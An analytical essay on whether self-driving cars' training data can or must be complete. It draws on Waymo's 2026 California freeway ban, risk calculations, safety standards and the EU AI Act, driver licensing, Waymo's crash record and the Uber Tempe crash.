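On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from all freeways in the state. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's finding that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesman said the latest incidents had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions, which followed the entries on 18 May.

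The DMV cited three cars that drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates this to 5 November, while KQED's article of 17 November places it in the previous week, so it is unclear whether these were the three cars Waymo reported for 9 November. If they were not, at least three of the eight earlier incidents happened on a single day or night and would form another cluster.

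The department's other example was a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles during a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars drive slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them, usually so that someone can clear a hazard ahead. A traffic break can begin within seconds anywhere on the freeway, so a map made before the trip cannot show it.

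Waymo then withdrew from freeways in all its American markets, which Potter lists as the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, and its service on other streets continued unchanged. The company filed the closed-lane recall on 19 November, together with another about police directing traffic, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers reported on 30 November that Waymo was still keeping its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent remedy.

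### Which conditions a company can exclude

Waymo's restrictions differed in how much the company had to know, and how soon. To keep cars off all freeways, it needs only a correct map and a route planner that follows it. Freeways are built slowly enough for the map to stay current, and a car that never joins one can't enter a closed lane there. The withdrawals in May and November therefore removed this danger without anyone having to list the ways crews close lanes. The ODD reply is strongest here because the boundary is fixed and already mapped.

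Flood risk is harder because it changes from hour to hour, though forecasts and known low-lying roads provide some warning. A company can add a wide margin, as Waymo did when it suspended service in four cities. A wider margin reduces the number of floods the cars will encounter, but it also makes the service less useful.

A lane closure is harder still, because other people create it and may not tell anyone who runs driverless cars. The six entries in Phoenix were into planned work zones, so somebody knew about each closure beforehand, and better data sharing could prevent such cases. The US Department of Transportation already supports a common format for this, the Work Zone Data Exchange, which road authorities can use to publish closures for navigation software. But a crew may start early or close a different lane from the one planned, and an emergency closure has no plan at all. The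 car then has to recognize the cones itself, and its ability to do so depends on its training, which the restriction was meant to make less important.

The reply is right that developers need data only for the domain in which a system operates, and that they can make some domains small enough to cover. But excluding a condition from the domain removes the need for data on it only if something other than the learned system enforces the exclusion, as a fence does at a mine or a route planner does for freeways. Otherwise the training data must still include the condition, because the system must at least recognize it.

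Excluding freeways entirely also has drawbacks that a count of freeway incidents leaves out. Engadget points out that it can make rides longer and more expensive. Passengers who still take the trip travel on streets with more junctions, cyclists and pedestrians, and American freeways have fewer deaths per mile than other roads. A company could therefore make its claim about data easier to defend while exposing people to more danger. Whether that happened here is unknown, because it depends on how safe Waymo's cars are on each kind of road and how many passengers choose another way to travel.

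Leaving the freeway does not keep the cars away from roadworks, because city streets have them too. Before lifting its ban, the California DMV wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road. It has not asked Waymo for a longer list of excluded conditions.

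## The reply that completeness should be judged by consequences

Another reply to the open-world argument holds that a gap in the data matters only if it leads to harm. For example, counting injuries, rather than gaps in its data, would show whether a company puts people in more danger by keeping its cars off freeways. On this view, developers need to show that the risk remaining after all safety measures (the residual risk) is acceptable, not that the data has no gaps. Of the four senses of completeness, only sufficiency for purpose then matters for its own sake.

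### Frequency, mishandling and severity

The risk from gaps is a sum over the missing conditions. For each missing condition *i*, let *p*ᵢ be the probability that the car meets it in a given situation, *m*ᵢ the chance that the car then mishandles it, and *s*ᵢ the severity of the harm that follows on average. The risk per situation is

*R* = Σ *p*ᵢ *m*ᵢ *s*ᵢ.

The missing mass is the sum of the *p*ᵢ alone, so it leaves out two of the three factors. As a result, the dataset with the smaller missing mass can be the riskier one. Suppose dataset A lacks 1% of the situations that a car meets, and each of these has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in serious harm. Dataset B lacks only 0.01%, but each of those has a one-in-a-hundred chance. The risk is 10⁻² × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁸ with A and 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶ with B. Dataset B is therefore a hundred times riskier, even though its missing mass is a hundred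 times smaller.

A fleet that passes a million pedestrians a day has 10,000 unfamiliar encounters a day and one serious injury about every 100 days if its network is trained on dataset A. With dataset B, it has only 100 unfamiliar encounters a day but about one serious injury a day. A might lack people with umbrellas, whom the network nearly always detects anyway, and B might lack people lying in the road.

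Under this formula, developers can also deal with a gap without collecting more data. If a laser scanner prevents 99 out of 100 of the injuries that dataset B would otherwise cause, B becomes as safe as A without any new images. Driving more slowly reduces the severity. If developers do collect more data, they should start with the conditions that contribute most to the sum relative to the cost of recording them.

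When the tail is heavy, the terms must be added up. An engineer who assessed Koopman's 100,000 kinds of unsafe surprise one at a time could dismiss each as negligible, yet the car would still meet an unsafe surprise every million miles.

### Acceptance criteria

Safety standards differ on whether to add the terms up. Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, compare three of them in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Carmakers who follow ISO 26262 usually assess each hazard separately and consider the vehicle safe if no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. The standard does not explicitly require them to calculate the total. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is based on overall risk and strongly recommends summing. It also counts damage to property and the environment, while ISO 26262 counts only harm to people.

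ISO 21448 comes closest to judging completeness by consequences. It distinguishes hazardous scenarios that developers know about from those they don't, and asks them to shrink the unknown group until no unreasonable risk remains, even if some scenarios are still unknown. Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd explain in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) that the acceptance criterion can be an accident rate, from which developers derive criteria for subsystems such as perception.

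Koopman and Widen object that the standard assumes developers can reduce risk to an acceptable level before release, which may be impossible if the tail is heavy. UL 4600 allows for more doubt about the initial estimate and requires developers to keep measuring safety and fixing problems after release.

The choice of criterion determines when a developer may stop filling gaps. If the limit is one serious injury per 10 million encounters, dataset A, with one per 100 million, is well within it. But British regulators ask for risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and photographs of people with umbrellas are cheap, so under that criterion the developer should probably add them. The British criterion must also be combined with a limit, because a car that injures someone every day is not safe enough, even if the developer has done everything practicable with dataset B.

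In practice, regulators rarely work from total risk. Koopman and Widen (2024) observe in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that both the British criterion and the American "absence of unreasonable risk" usually lead regulators to ask whether the company should have reduced one particular risk further. Waymo's recall over flooded roads fits this pattern, since it concerned a specific behaviour rather than the fleet's overall injury rate.

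### "Complete" in the EU's AI Act

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data behind high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. The Commission's 2021 proposal required datasets to be "free of errors and complete", a standard nobody could show they had met in an open world. The adopted wording is weaker. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page requires datasets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete", judged against the system's intended purpose.

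The phrase about the best possible extent concerns effort, while the reference to purpose means the data must be complete in a sense close to "sufficient for that purpose". The article also requires developers to identify gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them, which implies that some gaps don't prevent it. The accompanying recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67* reproduces, links good data to a system that performs "as intended and safely".

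But Article 10 sets no acceptable level of risk. The developer of dataset B might have made it as complete as possible and still have an unsafe car. Article 9 of the act, as adopted in 2024, addresses this by requiring developers to judge the residual risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Together the two articles require a reasonable effort on the data and an acceptable result from the system, but not proof that the data are complete.

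No court has had to interpret these duties, because they don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them and amended other parts of Article 10, but did not change the sentence on completeness. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

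Cars are not among those products. The act lists the law on vehicle approval in a separate section of product laws, and the act's data requirements can take effect there only through the industry's own rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to the same section, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. So Article 10 shows how legislators dealt with the word "complete", but it doesn't directly bind robotaxi makers.

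### Many causes, few kinds of harm

The risk sum seems to require a list of the missing conditions, which nobody has. One approach is to start from the harm instead. Nobody can list every possible cause of a crash, but a car injures people in only a few ways, mostly by colliding with something. A rule against collisions covers every cause that leads to one. If a car never drives into a solid object, it won't hit a sofa or a cow, and its developers don't need pictures of either.

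Since nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like, Burton and Herd propose simplifying the requirement for pedestrian recognition so that the system detects all obstacles, human or not. Engineers can quantify this requirement. At 50 km/h, a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 21 metres to stop. If a laser scanner reliably detects every solid object within that distance, the car can stop for any stationary one. The scanner therefore makes the car less likely to mishandle a huge number of conditions missing from the training data, including those nobody has thought of.

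This answers the third premise of the open-world argument. There is still no guarantee that the network will handle objects absent from its data, but the car no longer relies on the network alone. Engineers can assess the scanner by testing how well it detects objects of different sizes, shapes and surfaces, which is a much smaller task than collecting examples of every kind of pedestrian. Detection gets harder with speed. At 65 mph, the same car needs about 75 metres to stop, and a small object at that distance reflects much less of the scanner's light.

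The rule also has to take priority over the software that interprets the scene. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a bus with a pivot in the middle. The robotaxi detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking software ignored the rear half in favour of the front, and the car drove into the rear. The rule "Do not hit anything ahead" covers a bent bus, but the car crashed because its software could discard an object it had already detected.

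But if nothing can overrule the scanner, the car will also brake for steam and drifting plastic bags. Sudden braking is dangerous because drivers behind may not stop in time. Developers can reduce false alarms by training the car to recognize harmless objects, but the car may then mistake something that wasn't in its training data for a harmless object.

A rule about solid objects ahead does not cover some harms. Koopman and Widen mention robotaxis that dragged downed power lines and yellow emergency-scene tape down a street. Tape offers almost no resistance, but it matters because it marks an area people should keep out of. In another case, a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but struck her. After stopping, the robotaxi lost track of her and dragged her underneath it as it pulled over to the side of the road.

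Stopping, a car's usual response to an unfamiliar object, can also be dangerous. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a number that later rose to 74. Nobody definitively showed that any of these cases injured a person, but a stopped car that blocks a fire engine delays its arrival.

Defenders of the argument can add rules for these cases. After a collision, a car could stay where it is until it has located everyone involved. Koopman and Widen themselves propose that a car should leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is near, even if its software estimates no risk of collision. Each rule covers many causes, so a list of effects should grow much more slowly than a list of strange objects. But it still grows, and nobody can prove it is finished. A rule to injure nobody would cover every injury, but no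 sensor can check whether the car is following it. And a car must recognize fire engines to follow the rule about them, so the developers again need data on fire engines.

### How bad the unseen conditions are

For harms that no such rule covers, developers have to estimate the severity of conditions they have never seen. The cautious assumption is that every such condition ends in serious harm, so the risk equals the missing mass. That gives an estimate of one serious injury per 100 situations for dataset A and one per 10,000 for dataset B. A cautious developer would then choose B, which is actually more dangerous.

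The worst-case assumption also makes the reply pointless. To promise no more than one serious injury per 100 million encounters, a developer would have to show that the missing mass is below one in 100 million. By the rule of three, this takes 300 million encounters with no new kind. The developer would still have to prove probabilistic completeness, with a threshold 10,000 times stricter than in the earlier pedestrian example.

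An adapted Good–Turing estimate does better. Developers remove the kinds of condition that appear exactly once in the data, retrain the network, and measure in simulation how much harm it causes under those conditions. They add up the results and divide by the number of observations, *n*. The algebra is the same as for the ordinary estimate, except that each kind's term is multiplied by the harm that results when that kind is missing from the training data. On average, the result therefore almost exactly equals the risk from missing conditions.

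This works well if many kinds of condition are moderately harmful, but badly if a few are catastrophic. Suppose that one in 1,000 of Koopman's 100,000 kinds of surprise is fatal. After a billion miles, about 990 kinds have appeared once, and there is a 37% chance that none of them is fatal. In that case, the developers would estimate the risk of death from unseen surprises as zero, although about 99 fatal kinds remain and together kill someone about once per billion miles. Koopman (2024) put this difficulty on a slide as an equation in which a near-zero probability times a catastrophic consequence equals three question marks.

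Burton and Herd define a system as acceptably safe when its failure rate is low enough, counting each input in proportion to how often it occurs. But nobody fully knows how often each input occurs on real roads, and a simple test score gives every test image the same weight. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 9 of 9,000 daytime images and 20 of 1,000 night images, a test failure rate of 0.29%. If 30% of real encounters happen at night, the true rate is 0.67%, more than twice as high, even without counting conditions absent from the test.

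Burton and Herd sort such doubts using a scale by the economist Sheila Dow. The first level is randomness in the world itself, and the second is uncertainty that a confidence interval can express. The third concerns whether the evidence is complete, and the fourth whether people understand at all how the environment and the system are structured. Recording more of the same traffic narrows the confidence interval but may not reduce uncertainty at the fourth level. Burton and Herd place the definition of a pedestrian at that level, with "severe uncertainty and possibly ignorance".

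They conclude that a safety case needs both numbers and judgements about its assumptions. They also recommend limiting the complexity of the environment and continuing to collect evidence after release. If an assumption fails, the developer should restrict the system or withdraw it until a new argument is ready. This is a sensible way to manage uncertainty, but it means a single estimate of *R*, made before the car goes on sale, isn't enough to support the safety case.

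### Who bears the risk

Even a perfectly accurate sum of harms would leave out who gets hurt. Suppose two pedestrian detectors each cause one serious injury per 10 million encounters, so the sum is the same for both. The first spreads the risk evenly, while the second injures only wheelchair users because its training data lacked them. If wheelchair users account for one encounter in 1,000, each of their encounters with the second detector carries a one-in-10,000 chance of serious injury, a thousand times the average.

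Gaps in data can easily produce such patterns. Koopman and Widen warn that if a training set contains too few people in yellow clothing, a car may not recognize a construction worker in yellow as a worker, or even as a person. They argue that reducing total harm does not justify moving risk onto a vulnerable group. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that automated cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crossing, hit by a speeding car that ran a red light. He doubts the public would accept this.

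Koopman and Widen's other objection concerns negligence, the failure to take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take. Courts decide negligence case by case, and a good record doesn't excuse a particular act. They write that someone who saves 1,000 lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". An average over millions of other encounters doesn't give the parents of an injured child the answer they are owed about that child.

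Koopman's example is extreme, as he says himself, and it is partly about what the public would accept rather than what is right. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could reply that refusing those cars would mean 30,000 more deaths a year. But developers would seldom have to accept or refuse the cars as they are. Once they know that their cars hit children in school zones, they can correct this and keep most of the benefit. The example is more persuasive as a reason to look for such patterns than as a reason to reject cars that would save lives.

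Koopman would replace the single total with several thresholds, all of which a car must meet. One would limit the overall risk. Others would rule out a substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group, and violations of traffic law without a good reason. Giving some victims more weight in the sum wouldn't be enough, he argues, because a car could still make up for running red lights by protecting its passengers better. His proposal amends the reply about consequences more than it refutes it, since a limit for each group is still a sum of risks, only over fewer people. Article 10 of the AI Act similarly requires data sets to have appropriate statistical properties for the groups on whom a system will be used.

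Separate risk limits for each group need far more evidence than a single overall limit. If a fleet has a million encounters a day, 30 days without a serious injury would show, with 95% confidence, that the overall risk is below one in 10 million per encounter. Showing the same for wheelchair users would take 30 million encounters with them, or about 82 years of driving at 1,000 such encounters a day. Developers can shorten this by staging or simulating encounters with wheelchair users, because they know which group they are checking.

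They can't do this for a group or a situation that nobody has thought of. Koopman imagines a robotaxi that hits a child on a sled at a crossing because its training data contained no sleds. The gap might add almost nothing to the risk sum, and thresholds for named groups might not cover it. If people think an ordinary human driver would have stopped, he expects them to have little sympathy for the explanation that the case was rare.

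## The reply that human drivers are licensed without completeness

Human drivers also have gaps in their experience. Hardly any learner has practised for a child on a sled at a crossing. People get a licence after some practice and a short test, without having to prove that they have met every hazard, and society accepts the result, including the deaths. It therefore seems inconsistent to disqualify a machine because its training data is incomplete.

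The comparison with human drivers can support a modest claim, that completeness should not be demanded of any driver, or an ambitious one, that a driving test would be enough for a machine too. Several good objections to the ambitious claim don't apply to the modest one.

### What a licence rests on

In Great Britain, a learner takes a theory test, which includes video clips of developing hazards, and then drives with an examiner for about 40 minutes. Candidates fail if they make more than 15 minor faults or a single serious one. Britain has long set no minimum amount of practice. Its testing agency says learners average about 45 hours of lessons and 22 hours of private practice, or about 1,340 miles at 20 mph. California requires people under 18 to hold a learner's permit for six months and to practise for 50 hours, ten of them at night.

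The practical driving test proves little by itself. A 40-minute test at 20 mph covers about 13 miles. By the rule of three, finishing it without a serious fault shows only that the driver probably commits such faults less than once every four miles. Later experience also leaves gaps, since someone who drives 10,000 miles a year for 60 years covers 600,000 miles. More than half of such drivers will never meet a given event that occurs once per million miles.

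New drivers crash more often than others. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, drivers aged 16 to 19 have almost three times the fatal crash rate per mile of older drivers. Youth explains some of this, but inexperience matters too. In *Changes in collision rates among novice drivers during the first months of driving* (2003), Mayhew, Simpson and Pak found that new drivers' crash rates in Nova Scotia fell most steeply in the first six months after licensing. That drop is too fast for growing older to be the main reason.

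Many authorities have responded by restricting new drivers instead of testing them on more hazards. Under graduated licensing, California generally bars drivers under 18 from driving between 11 pm and 5 am, or with passengers under 20, for their first year unless an older driver is with them. Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling (2011) reviewed evaluations of such schemes in *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* and found that crashes per head of population among 16-year-olds typically fell by around 15% in the first year. Some of that fall comes from less driving, since the rate is not per mile. The restrictions work much like an operational design domain, in that regulators can keep 16-year-olds from driving at midnight because crashes are more common then, without knowing which hazards they would meet.

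Licensing a driver is a decision about risk, made without checking which situations the learner has seen. Authorities know from decades of records roughly how often people who pass the test later crash. They could treat a machine the same way by testing its skill, restricting it at first, and relaxing the restrictions after watching its record. If the open-world argument justified refusing to license machines because their experience is incomplete, it would also justify refusing every human driver.

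### The careful and competent driver in law

British law judges human drivers against a hypothetical competent and careful driver. Driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of that driver, and dangerous if it falls far below. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* extends this standard to automated vehicles by requiring ministers to write safety principles meant to ensure that the vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and make the roads safer overall. The act defines travelling "safely" as travelling "to an acceptably safe standard", so neither provision requires complete data. The official text still lists the duty to write the principles as not in force, and ministers cannot authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved the principles.

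In June 2026, the Department for Transport published a draft for consultation in *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft asks automated vehicles to match careful and competent drivers, not to surpass them, because such drivers are already better than average. The average includes people who are drunk, distracted or tired. The department considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and decided against it. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, a fair benchmark is hard to choose, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to allow the car on the road.

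The draft describes behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. Britain's driving-test agency has worked with the vehicle-approval agency to apply its examiners' assessment framework to automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a stricter standard, the driving proficiency required for admission to driving-examiner training.

This comes close to the ambitious claim. The department expects vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers to be collectively as safe as those drivers. That follows only if good behaviour in the tested situations carries over to the untested ones, which is the point in dispute. But besides these assessments, the vehicles need technical approval, and the British government must report on their performance every year.

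UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane without the driver watching the road. It shows how narrow a human benchmark can become when engineers quantify it. To decide which collisions the system must avoid when another vehicle cuts in, the regulation includes a model of an attentive driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, this driver covers 19 metres before the brakes act and needs about 42 metres to stop. The model can be used to judge how fast a system reacts, but not whether it would recognize a mattress or a child on a sled, because it assumes that the driver has already recognized the other vehicle. Koopman has a similar complaint about Waymo's model of a good driver, which starts only when a conflict is visible.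 He would also ask whether the car had already slowed down because nearby pedestrians were behaving chaotically.

The UN's newer rules cover automated driving systems in general and come in two versions because countries regulate cars differently. Twelve members, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted for a Global Technical Regulation on 24 June 2026, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The regulation doesn't automatically change American law, as the law firm Sidley Austin explained in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

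The other version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and is not yet in force. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the new rules to take effect in about a month. But the United Nations (2026) treaty notice of 30 July gives member countries six months to object. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest it could take effect is the end of January 2027.

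A Japanese delegate explained, in a report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, that both versions depend more on a safety case, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after release than on tests with a pass mark. Regulation 185 requires safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they define that driver and apply the concept, and does not presume that any one method is better than the others.

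The UN rules use the human driver as the standard for how safe a machine should be, but the kind of evidence a human gives an examiner isn't enough to show that a machine meets that standard.

### Waymo's crash record

A machine can now also be judged on its driving record, which a learner doesn't have. Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with no one at the wheel to that of human drivers in the same areas. Waymo (2026) reported 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries over more than 170 million miles. Its June 2026 update, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), puts the reduction at 94% over more than 220 million miles up to the end of March.

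Waymo also estimated how many crashes its cars had avoided. Dividing each estimate by the percentage reduction gives roughly how many crashes Waymo expected human drivers to have, and subtracting the estimate from that result gives roughly how many its own cars had. The last column gives a 95% interval that accounts only for random variation in Waymo's own crash count.

| Type of crash | Reduction | Crashes avoided | Expected of humans | Waymo's cars | Interval for the reduction |
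|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 94% | 47 | about 50 | about 3 | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 305 | about 372 | about 67 | 77% to 86% |
| Any reported injury | 82% | 707 | about 862 | about 155 | 79% to 85% |

A true reduction of only 82% in serious crashes would still be very large. But the change from 92% to 94% is not evidence of improvement. At the same human rate, human drivers would have about 39 serious crashes in 170 million miles, and a 92% reduction would also leave about three.

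According to release notes from Waymo (2025), the company takes its crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA and counts them regardless of who was at fault, so it can't improve its figures by blaming other drivers. The notes also describe a "dynamic" benchmark, which adjusts the human crash rate to the places where the cars drove. According to Waymo's data hub, the benchmarks cover surface streets, so the comparison can't show how safe the cars are on freeways.

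Waymo did the analysis itself, but it publishes its data and methods so that others can check them. CleanTechnica quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan as saying that the consistent results across cities supported the conclusions. *Automated vehicles* cites peer-reviewed Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. It also cites a study, using data provided by Waymo, that found 92% fewer insurance claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

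One weakness is that the human benchmark includes old cars without modern safety features. CleanTechnica, which is enthusiastic about the results, wants a comparison with human-driven cars of the same age that have common driver-assistance features, which would probably shrink the advantage. The Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents, a British charity, warned in its response to the government that overall comparisons can hide important differences, because human performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. A self-driving car could beat a benchmark that includes drunk drivers and still drive worse than a careful, competent person.

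The record provides very little evidence about deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about 2.4 deaths in 220 million miles. Waymo's three or so serious crashes could include from none to three fatal ones, so a 94% reduction in the combined category is compatible with no improvement in deaths. Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles without a death rises to about 435 million if there has been one death. At four million miles a week, Waymo's cars would have passed the lower figure in July 2026, but after one fatal crash, even one caused by another driver, they would need until the following spring to reach the higher figure. Koopman writes that no company yet has enough data for a credible conclusion about fatality rates.

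Still, the figures strongly support the modest claim. Nobody has shown that Waymo's training data are complete, yet its cars appear to injure far fewer people than human drivers do on the same streets. The figures don't support the ambitious claim, because the evidence comes from 220 million miles of driving rather than from a test.

### What a driving test takes for granted

The examiner can learn a lot in 40 minutes because the candidate is a person. By the age of 17, a candidate has spent years learning that children run after balls, that mattresses don't move on their own and that a person in a dinosaur costume is still a person. The examiner doesn't test any of this because almost nobody would fail. The examiner checks a few skills that people of that age may lack, such as using mirrors and judging gaps in traffic, and assumes common sense for the rest.

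A machine can have the skills that a driving test samples without the other skills that driving requires. A car might make every turn in the test perfectly and still mistake the dinosaur for a parade float. Authorities trust the test because they know how millions of people who passed it went on to drive, but that evidence doesn't apply to a driver that passes for different reasons. Similarly, a teacher can infer from ten good exam answers that a student understands the chapter, but not if the student memorised those answers.

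One could object that human common sense is overrated, since new drivers have years of it and still crash far more often than experienced ones. According to *Automated vehicles*, human error contributed to 88% of the collisions recorded in Great Britain in 2020. That figure is weak evidence of how many of them a machine would avoid, since nearly all the drivers were human, but it does show that common sense doesn't guarantee safety. A more direct response is that a long driving record can replace the presumption of common sense. If a car has handled 220 million miles of city traffic, it matters less whether it used common sense to do so. This response works for conditions like those in the record, but for others one would need to know how learned systems respond to things they were never shown.

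Koopman imagines a city where every car is automated and drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Each car could pass a driving test, and a regulator might find no specific defect to justify a recall. But the roads could become more dangerous than they are now, because young drivers are a small share of today's traffic, they soon mature, and other drivers often make up for their mistakes. So even if a machine had all the common sense of a young person, a test good enough for admitting a few novices at a time would be too weak for a fleet that replaces everyone.

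### One driver in a thousand cars

When a person misjudges a situation, the driver behind may well judge it correctly, but cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman told the journalist Junko Yoshida, "Computer drivers all react the same way." In December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled and blocked traffic across the city.

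Suppose that 1,000 human drivers each have a 2% chance of getting stuck when a power cut disables the traffic lights, independently of one another. About 20 of them get stuck, and the chance of more than 40 is tiny. Now suppose that 1,000 cars share one piece of software, which works in 98% of power cuts and fails in all the cars at once in the other 2%. The average is still 20 stuck cars per power cut, but no cars get stuck in 49 out of 50 power cuts, on average, and all 1,000 block the streets in the remaining one.

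Whether it is worse for many cars to fail at once depends on whether harm grows faster than the number of failures. If each stuck car only delayed ten people, the total delay in the long run would be the same whether the cars failed together or at different times. But a city can route ambulances around 20 blocked junctions and perhaps not around several hundred. Koopman thinks even 20 would be a problem during an earthquake. In separate crashes, where each car injures the people near it, shared software makes the total number of injuries less predictable but doesn't raise the average.

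Sharing also has an advantage, because a company can correct a mistake in every car after one of them has made it. Human novices each have to learn from their own mistakes, and a new cohort starts every year. The advantage disappears when all the cars meet a new situation within the same hour, as in a power cut, or when nobody notices the first mistake.

Shared software also makes the crash record harder to interpret. Koopman points out that any software update or expansion of the service area can undermine a prediction from past miles. An update can change how every car drives overnight, while a person's driving rarely changes that fast. Waymo can check for a rise in serious injuries fairly quickly. Its cars drive about 52 million miles in three months. Human drivers would have about 12 serious-injury crashes over that distance, so an update that made the cars as dangerous as human drivers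 would soon show up in the record. Waymo can't check quickly for deaths, because only about 0.6 would be expected over the same distance at the human rate.

### Holding someone answerable

People who drive badly can lose their licence, pay damages or go to prison, and they risk injury or death in a crash. Society trusts new drivers partly because of these deterrents, which don't work on software, so the licensing comparison seems incomplete.

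A company can be held responsible in the driver's place, at least in part. The draft British principles make a regulated body responsible for each authorised vehicle, and the underlying act provides for sanctions. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving worked much like a suspended licence. A company may respond to penalties more reliably than a teenager, since it employs people to study every crash.

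Deciding what should count as a penalty point is harder when many cars have in effect the same driver, a problem that Koopman raises without solving. In Britain, a driver who collects 12 points within three years normally loses their licence, and a speeding offence brings at least three. If each car in a fleet of 2,000 committed one speeding offence every five years, their shared driver would collect 12 points in less than four days. Counting offences per mile would be fairer to the company, but it would let a large fleet repeat the same dangerous mistake many times before reaching the limit, and a court would take such repetition seriously in a human driver. Koopman's list of requirements includes avoiding any behaviour for which a human driver could lose their licence.

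Accountability affects how hard the company looks for gaps in the training data and who pays when it misses one. It doesn't directly affect completeness, because the threat of a fine doesn't help a car recognize something new.

### What a good average leaves open

The crash record also puts an upper bound on the harm that unseen conditions have done so far. Waymo's count of about three serious crashes is compatible with a true rate of up to four per 100 million miles, compared with about 23 for human drivers. That bound covers all the conditions the cars met, including those missing from their training data. Defenders of the licensing comparison can fairly say that no one has this much evidence about a particular new driver.

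But a limit on the overall death rate doesn't limit the rate in any one condition. Suppose a situation comes up once every 500 million miles and the cars always kill someone in it. That would add 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, less than a fifth of the human rate, so the average would remain excellent. And 220 million miles of driving would probably not include a single case.

Human drivers have no such limit either. Someone who accepts the modest claim can tolerate a rare fatal blind spot if the total is low enough and the company removes the blind spot once it is known. The gap matters more when a condition is rare but affects a whole city at once. A major earthquake might hit San Francisco once in several decades. If none has happened while the cars were on the road, the record contains no evidence of how they would behave in one, however many miles they have driven.

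Koopman therefore proposes a full-scale rehearsal in San Francisco, modelled on airport emergency drills. He told Yoshida that he grew up across the street from a major airport, and that during its drills children covered in ash and red paint lay around the runway until ambulances came. American airports must hold such a drill every three years. Unlike a driving test, which checks whether the candidate can do what the examiner already has in mind, the drill is meant to reveal what the planners missed, such as a wrong telephone number for the emergency room or a hospital missing from the list.

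## What failures of deployed vehicles show about missing data

Companies also learn what they have missed when one of their vehicles fails on the road. Such a failure can come from a gap in the training data, which is how supporters of the open-world argument tend to read it, but a car can also mishandle something that its data covered well. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the car detected, what its software did with that information, and what the people responsible for the car were doing.

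Investigators or companies have explained six well-known cases in some detail, and their explanations point to four kinds of cause. The condition may have been missing from the data, the software may have misjudged a condition that was in the data, a software change may have introduced the fault, or the fault may have been in the wider operation, which includes safety drivers and remote staff.

### People and vehicles that the software misjudged

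On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. It was travelling at about 44 mph, so it was then about 110 metres from her. At that speed, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² can stop in less than 40 metres.

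The software first classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then kept changing the label, at times to "other" or "bicycle". After each change, it did not use her earlier positions to predict her path, so it failed to identify in time that she was crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks.

More pictures of people pushing bicycles might have helped the system label the pedestrian more consistently, but they would not have changed the rule that discarded her earlier positions, or Uber's decision to delay hard braking by a second to reduce false alarms. The safety driver, whose job was to catch such errors, was looking at her phone. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight of its safety drivers among the contributing factors.

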